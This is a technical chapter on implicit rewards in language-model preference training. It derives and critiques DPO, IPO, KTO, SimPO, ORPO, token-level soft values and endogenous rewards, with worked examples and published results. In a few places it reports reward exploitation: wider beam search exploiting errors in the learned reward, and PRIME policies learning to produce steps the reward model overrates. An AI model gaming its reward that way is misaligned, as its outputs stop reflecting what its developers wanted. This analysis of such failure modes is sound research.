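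The proof is short. Starting from any reward in the class, subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ gives a reward of the required form, with $\pi$ as the optimal policy. To see that there is only one, note that a reward of this form must satisfy

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 1$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward multiplies the sum on the left side by $e^{c/\beta}$, so the sum stays at one only if $c = 0$. For rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the sum is 2.15, and the only constant shift that brings it to one is subtracting 0.77 from each reward.

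The condition on the reference model is mild, since a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. The theorem also needs a finite $Z$, which bounded rewards ensure. However, the theorem guarantees only that some policy represents each class of rewards, not that a given network can compute that policy.

The choice of member also fixes the zero point of the implicit reward. A response gets a positive reward if the policy makes it more likely than the reference model does, whether or not it is a good response. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the implicit reward equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, so it can never be negative. In the example, this average is 0.30, while the average over the reference model's responses is $-0.27$. A model's own answers therefore get positive implicit rewards on average even if training has made the model worse.

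We can also start from a policy instead of a reward. Any policy that gives every response a positive probability is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. This is true of a policy trained by DPO and of one damaged by random noise in its weights. Having an implicit reward is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anyone's preferences. DPO contributes by fitting this reward to comparisons.

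### Preferences that no reward can fit

DPO has no separate reward model, but it still assumes that each response has a single score. Wills and colleagues work out what this costs when it is false. Let $f(y_1, y_2)$ be the log odds that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. As in the earlier example of circular preferences, differences between scores must cancel around any three responses:

$$f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1) = 0$$

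They prove the converse as well, so scores exist exactly when this sum, called the curl, is zero for every three responses.

Preferences that follow a consistent order can also break this rule. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 88% of the time. The log odds for A over B, B over C and C over A are 2, 2 and $-2$, which sum to 2. If the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores predict 81% for the first two preferences and 95% for A over C. These scores rank the options correctly but get the strengths of the preferences wrong. DPO would therefore train toward the wrong probabilities, because the strengths determine how far the optimal policy moves.

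Wills and colleagues bound the unavoidable loss by two terms. One reflects the network's limits and shrinks as the network grows, while the other depends on the average squared curl and remains however large the network is. They also prove, under extra assumptions that keep preferences and scores bounded, that some loss proportional to the curl must remain.

They also show that contextual preference accuracy falls short of its best possible value by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss. With an excess loss of 0.005, for example, the shortfall is at most 10 percentage points. This bound is reassuring about the direction in which training moves pairs of responses, but they state that it doesn't guarantee better answers.

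### Other objectives imply other rewards

Researchers have since changed almost every part of the DPO loss. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, sort the resulting methods by their model of preferences, by how they keep the policy near a reference, and by whether they train on a fixed dataset or on fresh samples. This classification is useful, but their claim that DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO are all special cases of one objective is too broad. Their general formula applies a convex function to the difference between two implicit rewards. KTO doesn't need pairs, and SimPO and ORPO have no reference model, so none of them fits. Their theorem covers only DPO, IPO and the older SLiC-HF, and even SLiC-HF usually omits the reference model.

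The table compares the methods by the reward each one implies. Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, and rewards may also include a constant for each prompt.

| Objective | Implied reward | Reference model? | Optimum of a KL-regularized objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | yes | yes, if preferences follow Bradley-Terry |
| IPO | $\tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | yes | yes, with win rate as the reward |
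| KTO | $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | yes | not in general |
| SimPO | $(\beta/n) \log \pi$ | no | no, though a simpler version maximizes reward plus entropy |
| ORPO | $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p = \pi^{1/n}$ | no | no |
| DPO with another f-divergence | $\beta f'(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | yes | no, but it is the optimum for that divergence |

The first three objectives and the last rank responses by how much more likely they have become, while SimPO and ORPO rank them by how likely they are now, averaged over tokens. The two rankings can differ for the same model. If the three answers are equally long, DPO's reward ranks C highest for the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$, while SimPO's ranks B highest. A claim about which responses a model's implicit reward favors is therefore incomplete without the formula used to calculate that reward.

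**IPO.** Identity preference optimization starts from a broader objective called ΨPO. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) presents it, the policy should maximize the average of $\Psi(P(y \succ y'))$, where $y'$ comes from a fixed comparison policy and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function, minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. If $\Psi$ is the log odds and preferences follow Bradley-Terry, this is the RLHF objective again. IPO leaves the probability as it is, so its reward is the response's average win rate. It doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption, which, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), was the motivation for it. If $\rho(y)$ is the log of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for response $y$, the loss is

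$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Win rates cannot exceed one, which limits how far IPO training moves the policy. If one of two responses to a prompt wins 88% of the time and $\beta = \tau = 0.1$, DPO's target for the difference in log ratios is 20 and IPO's is 3.8. If the better response wins 99.9% of the time, DPO's target grows to 69, while IPO's is still just under 5. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out a drawback of this fixed limit. If the reference model favors the rejected response by 1,000 to 1, a policy with zero IPO loss at $\tau = 0.1$ still favors it by about 7 to 1.

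Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from responses individually labeled "good" or "bad" instead of from pairs. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the reward $\hat r$ by the same log ratio as DPO, and notes that at the RLHF optimum this equals the true reward minus $\beta \log Z$. But the KTO loss doesn't generally lead to that optimum. It values a good response at $\sigma(\hat r - z)$ and a bad one at $\sigma(z - \hat r)$, where $z$ is a baseline based on the policy's current KL divergence. If a fraction $q$ of the labels on a response are "good" and both labels have equal weight, the expected value is $(1-q) + (2q-1)\,\sigma(\hat r - z)$. For a fixed baseline, this keeps rising with $\hat r$ whenever $q$ is above one half. Training therefore pushes the reward up without limit both for a response that 51% of people approve of and for one that 99% approve of, so the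 final reward doesn't reflect how many people approve.

KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues also ran a version of PPO on fixed data, with rewards of $+1$ for chosen responses and $-1$ for rejected ones. This version did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. A loss can evidently train a good model without fitting a well-calibrated reward.

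**SimPO and ORPO.** Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. They therefore made that average the reward, dropped the reference model, and required the chosen response to win by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

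Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive part of this from a different objective. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus of $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, which is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a reference model that assigns all responses equal probability. The optimal policy is then proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, so the reward is $\alpha \log \pi$ plus a constant that cancels as before. They acknowledge that dividing by length and adding the margin don't follow from this derivation.

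The margin changes the meaning of the reward. With $\gamma = 1$ and two equal rewards, the formula gives each response a 27% chance of beating the other, but the two chances should sum to 100%. If people choose one response 88% of the time, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 2.88 instead of 2.

SimPO nevertheless beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that measure win rates against a strong model. In the same experiments, IPO usually did worse than DPO despite its much cleaner derivation. The entropy derivation probably doesn't explain SimPO's success either. Çağatan and Akgün used an entropy bonus for reinforcement learning on fresh samples, and every run with a 2.8-billion-parameter model ended up worse than the fine-tuned model it started from. The ordinary KL penalty worked well at a higher learning rate. They suspect that SimPO's fixed dataset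 and margin largely substitute for a reference model.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) departs further from the theory. It trains on the chosen responses directly, as in supervised fine-tuning, and adds a term that compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses. The supervised term pulls the policy toward the distribution of chosen responses, so even perfect training wouldn't produce the policy that best balances a reward against a KL penalty.

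**Other divergences.** Raheja and Pochhi define an f-divergence as the average of $f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference model's responses, where $f$ is convex and $f(1) = 0$. If we replace the KL penalty with $\beta$ times this divergence and set the derivative to zero, we get

$$r(x,y) = \beta f'\left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) + c(x)$$

as long as the optimum gives every response a positive probability. The constant $c(x)$ cancels in comparisons, so the DPO method still works. For the usual KL penalty, $f(u) = u \log u$ and the formula gives the log ratio. For the KL divergence in the other direction, $f(u) = -\log u$ and the reward is $-\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. Applied to the optimal three-answer policy at $\beta = 1$, this second formula makes B better than A by 1.36 and C better than B by 0.50, where the log ratio makes both gaps 1. Because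 $f'$ is increasing, the order never changes. The sizes of the gaps depend on which penalty we assume, and a model's probabilities don't reveal which one its developers used.

### Does supervised fine-tuning also learn a reward?

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate demonstrations, with no comparisons or rejected answers. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that this too is a special case of implicit reward learning. They begin with an imitation problem, which is to find the policy that minimizes an f-divergence from the demonstrators' distribution $\pi_E$ plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. A standard step in convex optimization turns this into a search over rewards. In terms of whole responses to one prompt, it becomes

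$$\max_r \Big[ -\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[f^*(-r)\big] - \max_\pi \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big) \Big]$$

where $f^*$, the convex conjugate of $f$, is another function computed from $f$. The inner maximum is the RLHF objective, and its value is $\beta \log Z$. If $f^*(t) = t$, the expression in brackets becomes the demonstrators' average of $r - \beta \log Z$. That is their average of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the optimal policy for $r$. Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is fixed, the best $\pi$ is the one that makes the demonstrations most likely, which is exactly the goal of supervised fine-tuning.

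The algebra works, but the choice of divergence is a problem. Wang and colleagues get $f^*(t) = t$ from total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For total variation, that formula holds only when $t$ is between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. They limit the reward's range at the start of their proof but later drop the limit, which changes the result a great deal. In the three-answer example, suppose the demonstrators always answer C. With $\beta = 1$, imitation under total variation raises C's probability from 10% to only 23%, whereas supervised fine-tuning pushes it toward 100%.

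We can repair the argument with a different penalty, one that is zero if the policy matches the demonstrators exactly and infinite otherwise. This penalty corresponds to $f^*(t) = t$, with no limits on $t$. It also explains why the KL term has no effect on the updates in supervised fine-tuning, which Wang and colleagues regard as a flaw. The policy must match the demonstrators exactly, so the KL term cannot change which policy is optimal.

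Supervised fine-tuning fits an implicit reward that, with enough data, equals $\beta \log(\pi_E/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This measures how much more often demonstrators give a response than the reference model does. If the reference model gives answers A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and demonstrators choose them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, the implicit rewards at $\beta = 1$ are $-0.69$, 0 and 1.39. B gets zero because the reference model already gave it as often as the demonstrators do, whether or not they think it is a good answer. Unlike DPO's reward, which comes from people's judgments of which answer is better, this reward comes only from how often people write each answer.

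Wang and colleagues reasoned that without an active KL term, supervised fine-tuning should take smaller steps. They lowered its learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for Llama-3-8B and to $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for Mistral-7B, then ran DPO with unchanged settings. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral. But with SimPO as the second stage, Mistral's score on Arena-Hard fell from 22.6% to 14.9%. Smaller steps might help for many reasons, such as less overfitting to the demonstrations, so the gains are weak evidence for the theory.

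They also tried two losses derived from other divergences, in which the KL term does affect the updates. Models fine-tuned with these losses scored slightly lower on AlpacaEval 2 before DPO but higher after it, by 0.2 to 0.7 points for Llama and 1.6 to 2.1 points for Mistral. This is a more direct test than changing the learning rate, though the gains for Llama are so small that they could be noise.

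## Do next-token scores contain rewards for whole answers?

DPO and related methods score complete answers, but a language model writes one token at a time. To give every complete answer the right probability, the model's logits must reflect both how good each token is and what could follow it. We can calculate exactly what the logits must contain, and reversing this calculation turns any language model's logits into a reward for every token. Researchers have built several training methods on such rewards.

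### Text generation as a decision process

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state $s$ is the prompt plus the text so far, the action $y$ is the next token, and the new state, written $s \oplus y$, is the old state with that token appended. Each token has an immediate reward $r(s,y)$, and the reward of an answer is the sum over its tokens. A reward model that scores only finished answers also fits this scheme, since we can assign the whole score to the last token and zero to the others.

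Blondel and colleagues use this framing to convert a whole-text energy-based model into an autoregressive one. They leave out the reference model and set $\beta$ to 1. (To restore both, divide each reward by $\beta$ and add $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)$.) A response then has probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The conversion uses two functions that depend on each other:

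$$q(s,y) = r(s,y) + V(s \oplus y), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{y'} e^{q(s,y')}$$

The soft value $V(s)$ of a partial text $s$ is the log of the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all possible continuations, and it is zero for a finished text. The soft Q-function $q(s,y)$ adds the immediate reward for token $y$ to the soft value of the resulting text. This relationship is called the soft Bellman equation in reinforcement learning.

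A model with $q$ as its logits reproduces the energy-based model exactly. The softmax denominator at state $s$ is $e^{V(s)}$, so each token's log probability is $r(s,y) + V(s \oplus y) - V(s)$. When we add these log probabilities along a response, every soft value cancels except the first, which leaves the total reward minus $V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is $\log Z$ for the prompt $x$.

Suppose a response has exactly two tokens, each either a or b. The first token earns 0 if it is a and 1 if it is b. After a, the second token earns 2 for a and 0 for b. After b, it earns 0 either way. The soft values after the first token are

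$$V(\text{a}) = \log(e^2 + e^0) = 2.13, \qquad V(\text{b}) = \log(e^0 + e^0) = 0.69$$

The logits for the first token are therefore $0 + 2.13 = 2.13$ for a and $1 + 0.69 = 1.69$ for b, so the softmax probability of a is 61%. It would be only 27% if the logits included just the immediate rewards. The whole-response formula also gives the higher probability. The responses aa, ab, ba and bb have total rewards of 2, 0, 1 and 1, and the exponentials of these rewards are 7.39, 1, 2.72 and 2.72. The responses that start with a contribute 8.39 of the total of 13.83, or 61%.

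The inverse mapping recovers the rewards from the logits:

$$r(s,y) = q(s,y) - V(s \oplus y)$$

In the example, this gives $2.13 - 2.13 = 0$ for a and $1.69 - 0.69 = 1$ for b. Blondel and colleagues prove that the mapping is a bijection, so each reward function $r$ corresponds to exactly one function $q$, and vice versa. Because a text only gets longer, we can solve the soft Bellman equation by starting from the finished responses and working backwards. In many other reinforcement learning problems, an agent can return to an earlier state, and we have to solve the equation by repeated approximation.

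Calculating rewards from logits takes far less computation than calculating logits from rewards. It requires only the softmax denominators along the response, which the model computes anyway. With the 50,096-token vocabulary and 40-token continuations mentioned earlier, that is about two million terms. Calculating logits from rewards requires the soft value of every possible partial text, which involves the earlier sum with $10^{188}$ terms.

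### Learning soft values without computing them

Training avoids this sum by learning from samples. If we draw many responses from the two-token distribution, about 61% start with a. We can count these without knowing the rewards or the soft values, because the frequency of a first token already includes every possible continuation.

Blondel and colleagues prove a general version. One can train an energy-based model to make observed responses probable as wholes, or train an autoregressive model to predict each token from the true tokens before it. If both models can represent any function, the two losses have the same minimum, and the mapping converts one solution into the other. According to this result, the next-token objective itself does not prevent a model from learning to plan, although other researchers had argued that it is inherently short-sighted. A network may still fail to reach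 the objective's minimum. In a plain-language summary for the ICML 2026 conference, Blondel and colleagues write that a perfect next-token predictor acts as if it had planned its entire response in advance. This does not mean that it plans, since a table of observed frequencies would act the same way in the two-token example without planning anything.

Real networks only approximate $q$. If $q^*$ holds the correct logits and responses have at most $T$ tokens, then

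$$\mathrm{KL} \le 2T \max_{s,y} |q^*(s,y) - q(s,y)|$$

The bound holds for the KL divergence between the two models in either direction. For a response of 1,000 tokens and a largest logit error of 0.01, it allows a divergence of 20, which guarantees very little, mostly because the bound is loose for small errors. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, limits the divergence at each token to half the squared error, which lowers the total to 0.05. The error must also be small in every possible context, including ones that never occur in training, and this condition is harder to meet. Blondel and colleagues show that some Transformer (the standard language model architecture) can make the error as small as we like, but their proof requires the model's internal vectors to grow with the size of the vocabulary.

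Experiments tested the theory on tiny synthetic language models, where $Z$ could be computed exactly. The energy-based network could attend to tokens in both directions, while the autoregressive one could attend only to earlier tokens. Both reached the same minimum loss with nearly identical loss curves, and the mapping converted one model's scores into the other's logits. This confirms the algebra, but results from such small models don't show how well a large network learns soft values for long answers.

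Blondel and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The logits have to combine an immediate score with a summary of all possible futures, and the network must compute both from the preceding text alone. Suppose a prompt asks for the prime factors of a very large number. A reward function can check a finished answer by multiplying, but the logits for the first digit must already depend on the factors. The equivalence doesn't show how much harder $q$ is to learn than $r$. Blondel and colleagues also leave open how much written-out reasoning, which lets a model work on the problem before it answers, reduces this difficulty.

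### Which tokens deserve the credit?

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) apply the same equations to DPO. They conclude that any language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some token-level reward, since we can treat its logits as $q$ and compute $r$ with the inverse mapping. Like the earlier result that every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, this places no restriction on the model. They note that the resulting reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. The reward for a single token also isn't unique, because adding a constant to all the logits at one position moves reward between neighboring tokens without changing any probability.

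DPO's reward for a token avoids this last problem because it depends on probabilities instead of raw logits. With the reference model and $\beta$ restored, it is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)} = r(s,y) + V(s \oplus y) - V(s)$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage, meaning how much better the prospects are after choosing it than before. The table shows the two-token example with $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives a and b equal probability at every step.

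| Response | True token rewards | Total | Probability | DPO token rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0, 2 | 2 | 53% | 0.19, 0.57 | 0.76 |
| ab | 0, 0 | 0 | 7% | 0.19, −1.43 | −1.24 |
| ba | 1, 0 | 1 | 20% | −0.24, 0 | −0.24 |
| bb | 1, 0 | 1 | 20% | −0.24, 0 | −0.24 |

The two totals differ by 1.24 for every response, so they predict the same preferences, but the rewards for individual tokens differ. Starting with b earns a true reward of 1, yet its DPO reward is negative because it gives up the chance of earning 2 on the next token. A positive DPO reward therefore means that a token improved the model's prospects according to its implicit reward, not that the token is good in itself.

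Rafailov and colleagues prove that every token-level reward is equivalent to one of this form, with the same optimal policy and the same predicted preferences. DPO could therefore learn from comparisons of whole responses which tokens deserve credit. They looked for evidence of this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, the poster had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. They changed a correct summary so that it described an offer of $250,000 for a management position. The DPO rewards decreased for the incorrect tokens and stayed about the same elsewhere, even for the correct words between the two errors. This is encouraging, but they present only a handful of examples and call the evidence qualitative.

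Rafailov and colleagues also measured how search affects summary quality. If we search for the partial text with the highest reward plus soft value, and include the reference model's log probability in the reward, the soft values cancel again and the search finds the text that is most likely under the DPO policy. Beam search does this approximately by keeping several promising partial texts at each step. On 256 test prompts, using five beams instead of one improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Additional beams made the summaries much longer and worse. Rafailov and colleagues think this happened because the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward. If so, the model's implicit reward was accurate enough to guide a search with five beams, but not a wider one.

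The formula also explains a method for steering a large model without training it. The method divides a small model's next-token probabilities after preference training by those before it, raises this ratio to a power, and multiplies the large model's next-token probabilities by the result. This adds a multiple of the small model's estimate of each token's advantage to the large model's logits.

### Process rewards from outcome labels

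Credit for individual steps is especially useful in mathematical reasoning, where a solution can go wrong at a single step. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. Labels for steps are expensive, so Math-Shepherd automatically estimates whether a step is promising by sampling several continuations from it and checking how many reach the right answer. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires generating 80 continuations.

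Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, obtain step scores without this work. They train an outcome reward model whose reward for a solution is DPO's log ratio $\hat r$, and then score a partial solution by the same ratio over the tokens so far. The method rests on an identity:

$$\sum_{i \le t} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[ e^{\hat r(y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, y_{\le t} \right]$$

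The right-hand side averages the exponentiated rewards over all the ways the reference model could finish the solution. Inside the average, the reference model's probabilities for the continuation cancel, leaving the ratio for the partial solution times the total probability that $\pi$ gives to all continuations, which is one. In the two-token example, the continuations of a have implicit rewards of 0.76 and $-1.24$. Their plain average is $-0.24$, but their exponential average is 0.19, the value in the table. The score of a step is the change in this exponential average from the start of the step to its end.

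The identity holds for any two language models, so it cannot show that the scores are accurate. It guarantees only that the score of a partial solution agrees with the rewards the same model would give to finished solutions, most of which never appear in the training data. To test the scores, Yuan and colleagues took 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labeled every solution right or wrong, and trained reward models with four different losses. They then used each reward model to choose the best of 4, 16 or 64 new solutions from three other runs of language models, judging each solution by its worst step. The figures are average accuracies on a set of competition problems, where a single attempt succeeds 39.1% of the time.

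| Reward model | Accuracy after selection |
|---|---|
| Log ratio, DPO loss | 50.4% |
| Log ratio, NCA loss (a relative of DPO) | 49.4% |
| Log ratio, cross-entropy on right/wrong labels | 48.4% |
| Log ratio, KTO loss | 45.7% |
| Math-Shepherd, same data | 47.8% |
| Best existing open reward models | 49.1% |

Math-Shepherd needed 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the log-ratio model did not improve it further, although those labels are noisy. However, the cross-entropy and KTO versions both did worse than choosing the most common answer, and beat that method only when combined with it.

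Reward models of this kind are still language models, so Yuan and colleagues also tested how well they solve the problems. Llama solved 45.2% before this training. Afterward, the KTO version solved 46.6%, the NCA version 35.6%, the cross-entropy version 28.6% and the DPO version, which was the best judge, only 25.8%. That result is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the theory, in which the policy is optimal for the reward it uses to judge. The DPO version's own solutions also get positive implicit rewards on average, as we saw earlier, even though three quarters of them are wrong. The most likely explanation is that the reward is fairly accurate on solutions that resemble the training data but too high on the unusual ones that the trained model now writes.

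PRIME, a reinforcement learning method, trains the reward model alongside the policy to keep the reward model accurate. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the policy generates several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and the log-ratio model trains on the resulting labels. The policy's update then combines the step scores with the reward for a correct final answer. The survey also notes that adding up imperfect step scores lets their errors accumulate, and that the policy can learn to produce steps that the reward model overrates.

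### How reliable are the scores of unfinished answers?

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on outcomes leaves the credit for individual tokens "weakly identified". The two-token example shows how this can happen even though the identity is exact. Suppose the training data contain only aa and ba, and the model fits their total rewards perfectly. A policy that starts with the token a 80% of the time, instead of 61%, can adjust its second-token probabilities so that aa and ba are each as likely as before. It fits the data equally well, but scores the prefix b at $-0.92$ instead of $-0.24$. Only labels for ab and bb would reveal the difference.

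Gao and colleagues tested reward models on choosing among solutions in the same format as the training data, and on ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors in solutions with a different format. ProcessBench tests credit assignment systematically, which the Reddit examples did not. The table includes Q-RM, an explicit reward model, for comparison. Higher is better in every column.

| Reward model | Choosing solutions, 0.6B model | Choosing solutions, 8B model | Finding errors, 0.6B model | Finding errors, 8B model |
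|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio, cross-entropy | 25.1 | 46.7 | 25.4 | 42.2 |
| Log ratio, DPO | 26.3 | 46.7 | 27.8 | 42.4 |
| Q-RM | 27.1 | 47.3 | 38.2 | 45.3 |
| IPVRM | 28.1 | 46.8 | 39.1 | 45.6 |

With the small model, the first two methods choose solutions almost as well as the others but are much worse at finding errors. IPVRM, which Gao and colleagues propose, also uses a log ratio, but it trains the score of every partial solution, averaged per token, to predict whether the finished solution was correct. The log ratio therefore does not explain the poor results. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between IPVRM and the cross-entropy version shrinks from 13.7 points to 3.4, so weak identification may matter less for larger models, at least on this test.

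Poor step scores can do more harm in training than in selection. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning that checked only the final answer led to an average accuracy of 14.5% on five math benchmarks. Adding step scores from the cross-entropy model lowered this to 13.3%, while adding IPVRM's raised it to 16.3%. PRIME reached 15.2%. PRIME beat the plain answer check on both Qwen base models and lost to it on both Llama base models, always by less than a percentage point. These comparisons come from a paper proposing a competing method, but they suggest that PRIME's step scores add little in this setup.

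Even IPVRM's scores carry little information about single tokens. Gao and colleagues cut solutions off at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens at each, and let the model finish. When one branch ended in a correct answer and another didn't, the partial solution's score ranked them correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The change in score from the new token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success. The low correlation is unsurprising, because one token rarely decides the outcome of a long solution and a single attempt at finishing is a noisy measure of a token's value. But it means we shouldn't read a token's reward as an estimate of how much the token helped.

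### Does every pretrained model contain a reward model?

All of these rewards required labels of some kind. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, claim that a good general reward model is already present in any language model that has learned to predict the next token. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from the behavior of an expert. One version of it looks for the function $Q$ that maximizes the sum, over the expert's choices, of

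$$Q(s,y) - \alpha \log \sum_{y'} e^{Q(s,y')/\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a temperature. This is $\alpha$ times the log probability of the expert's token if $Q/\alpha$ are the logits, so ordinary next-token training already solves the problem. Li and colleagues then apply the inverse mapping to the logits to obtain what they call the endogenous reward.

For a complete response, the soft values cancel again, and the endogenous reward is $\alpha \log \pi(y \mid x)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. It therefore ranks answers to a given prompt by how likely the model is to write them. Li and colleagues likewise explain that a response that occurs often in the training data gets a higher reward. Whether this rewards good answers depends on the "expert", who in pretraining is everyone whose text is in the dataset, so a widespread misconception would outrank a correct but unusual explanation.

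The main guarantee for the endogenous reward avoids this problem by assuming that the expert is optimal for the true reward, with a bonus for entropy. The preference probabilities predicted by the endogenous reward then differ from the true ones by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$, where $H$ is the length of the response and $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest error in any token's log probability. With $\alpha = 1$, 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 5. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is useful only for much smaller errors or much shorter answers.

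The paper presents an existing method as a special case of its theory. The method prompts a model with a question, an answer, and a request to judge whether the answer is correct, then uses the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. This may well work better than scoring the answer by its own likelihood, since it draws on what the model has learned about judging answers. But the theory doesn't quite cover this method, because the answer is now part of the prompt. The term that depends only on the prompt therefore differs between answers and no longer cancels when they are compared.

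Li and colleagues also propose training a model on its own endogenous reward. They prove that this improves the guarantee on the model's performance, from a shortfall that can grow with the square of the response's length to one that grows in proportion to it. This is a comparison of worst cases, and Blondel and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which the amount of data needed for imitation doesn't depend on length at all. We can see what the training does from the formula for $\pi^*$. If a model serves as its own reference model, the optimal policy is proportional to

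$$\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\alpha \log \pi(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

With $\alpha = \beta$, training squares every probability and renormalizes. In the three-answer example, the reference model's 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. C, the answer with the highest true reward, falls to 2%. Training this way makes likely answers more likely, which helps when a model's most likely answer tends to be right, but it adds no information about which answers are good.

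In mathematics, next-token scores often do contain rewards for whole answers. In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct served as a judge with no reward training, using only its log probabilities, and raised accuracy from 39.1% to 45.8%. That gain was more than half of what the best trained version achieved. However, the model had already gone through preference training, so the gain may not come from pretraining alone. Li and colleagues report that the endogenous reward beats prompting a model to act as a judge and can surpass explicit reward models. In tests by Gao and colleagues, however, it was the worst method for choosing solutions with all four base models, scoring 21.2 with the smallest Qwen model and 40.5 with the largest. At finding errors, it beat both log-ratio methods with the smallest Qwen model, scoring 30.6, but it scored only 30.8 with the largest, where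 the log-ratio methods reached 42.

Results are likely to be worse in writing, where a predictable text is rarely the best one. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a "triviality bias", in which a model trained on its own log probabilities drifts toward safe, repetitive text. The paper proves that the policy with the highest expected log probability at a single step always picks the most likely token. The proof leaves out the KL penalty, which would soften the effect to the kind of sharpening calculated above.

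The endogenous reward did better in their experiments than the name of the bias suggests. They started from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model and used the average log probability per token as the reward. Scores rose on eight of nine writing measures, for example from 83.1 to 84.5 on a test of long texts, and fell slightly on the ninth. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks rose from 44.1% to 48.9% for a Qwen model and from 30.9% to 31.9% for a Llama model. These results may overstate how well the reward works, because language models judged the writing and the training compared each group of generated texts with a reference text from the dataset, which is a form of outside supervision.

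The clearest evidence of the bias comes from individual sentences. Wang and colleagues had three language models pick out the best-written sentences in 10,000 texts. The endogenous reward gave these sentences an average of $-1.11$ and ordinary sentences $-1.08$, so it slightly preferred the ordinary ones. Their corrected reward is

$$\log \pi_s + k\,(1 - \pi_s)^{\lambda} \log \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b}$$

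where $\pi_s$ and $\pi_b$ are the probabilities of a token after and before fine-tuning on good writing, and $k$ and $\lambda$ are positive constants. The added term favors tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, unless they are already nearly certain. It reversed the order, to $-0.80$ for the best sentences and $-0.93$ for the others, and increased the score on long texts to 86.3. The correction doesn't work alone, though. Without the plain log probability, the score fell to 76.2, well below that of the model before reinforcement learning.

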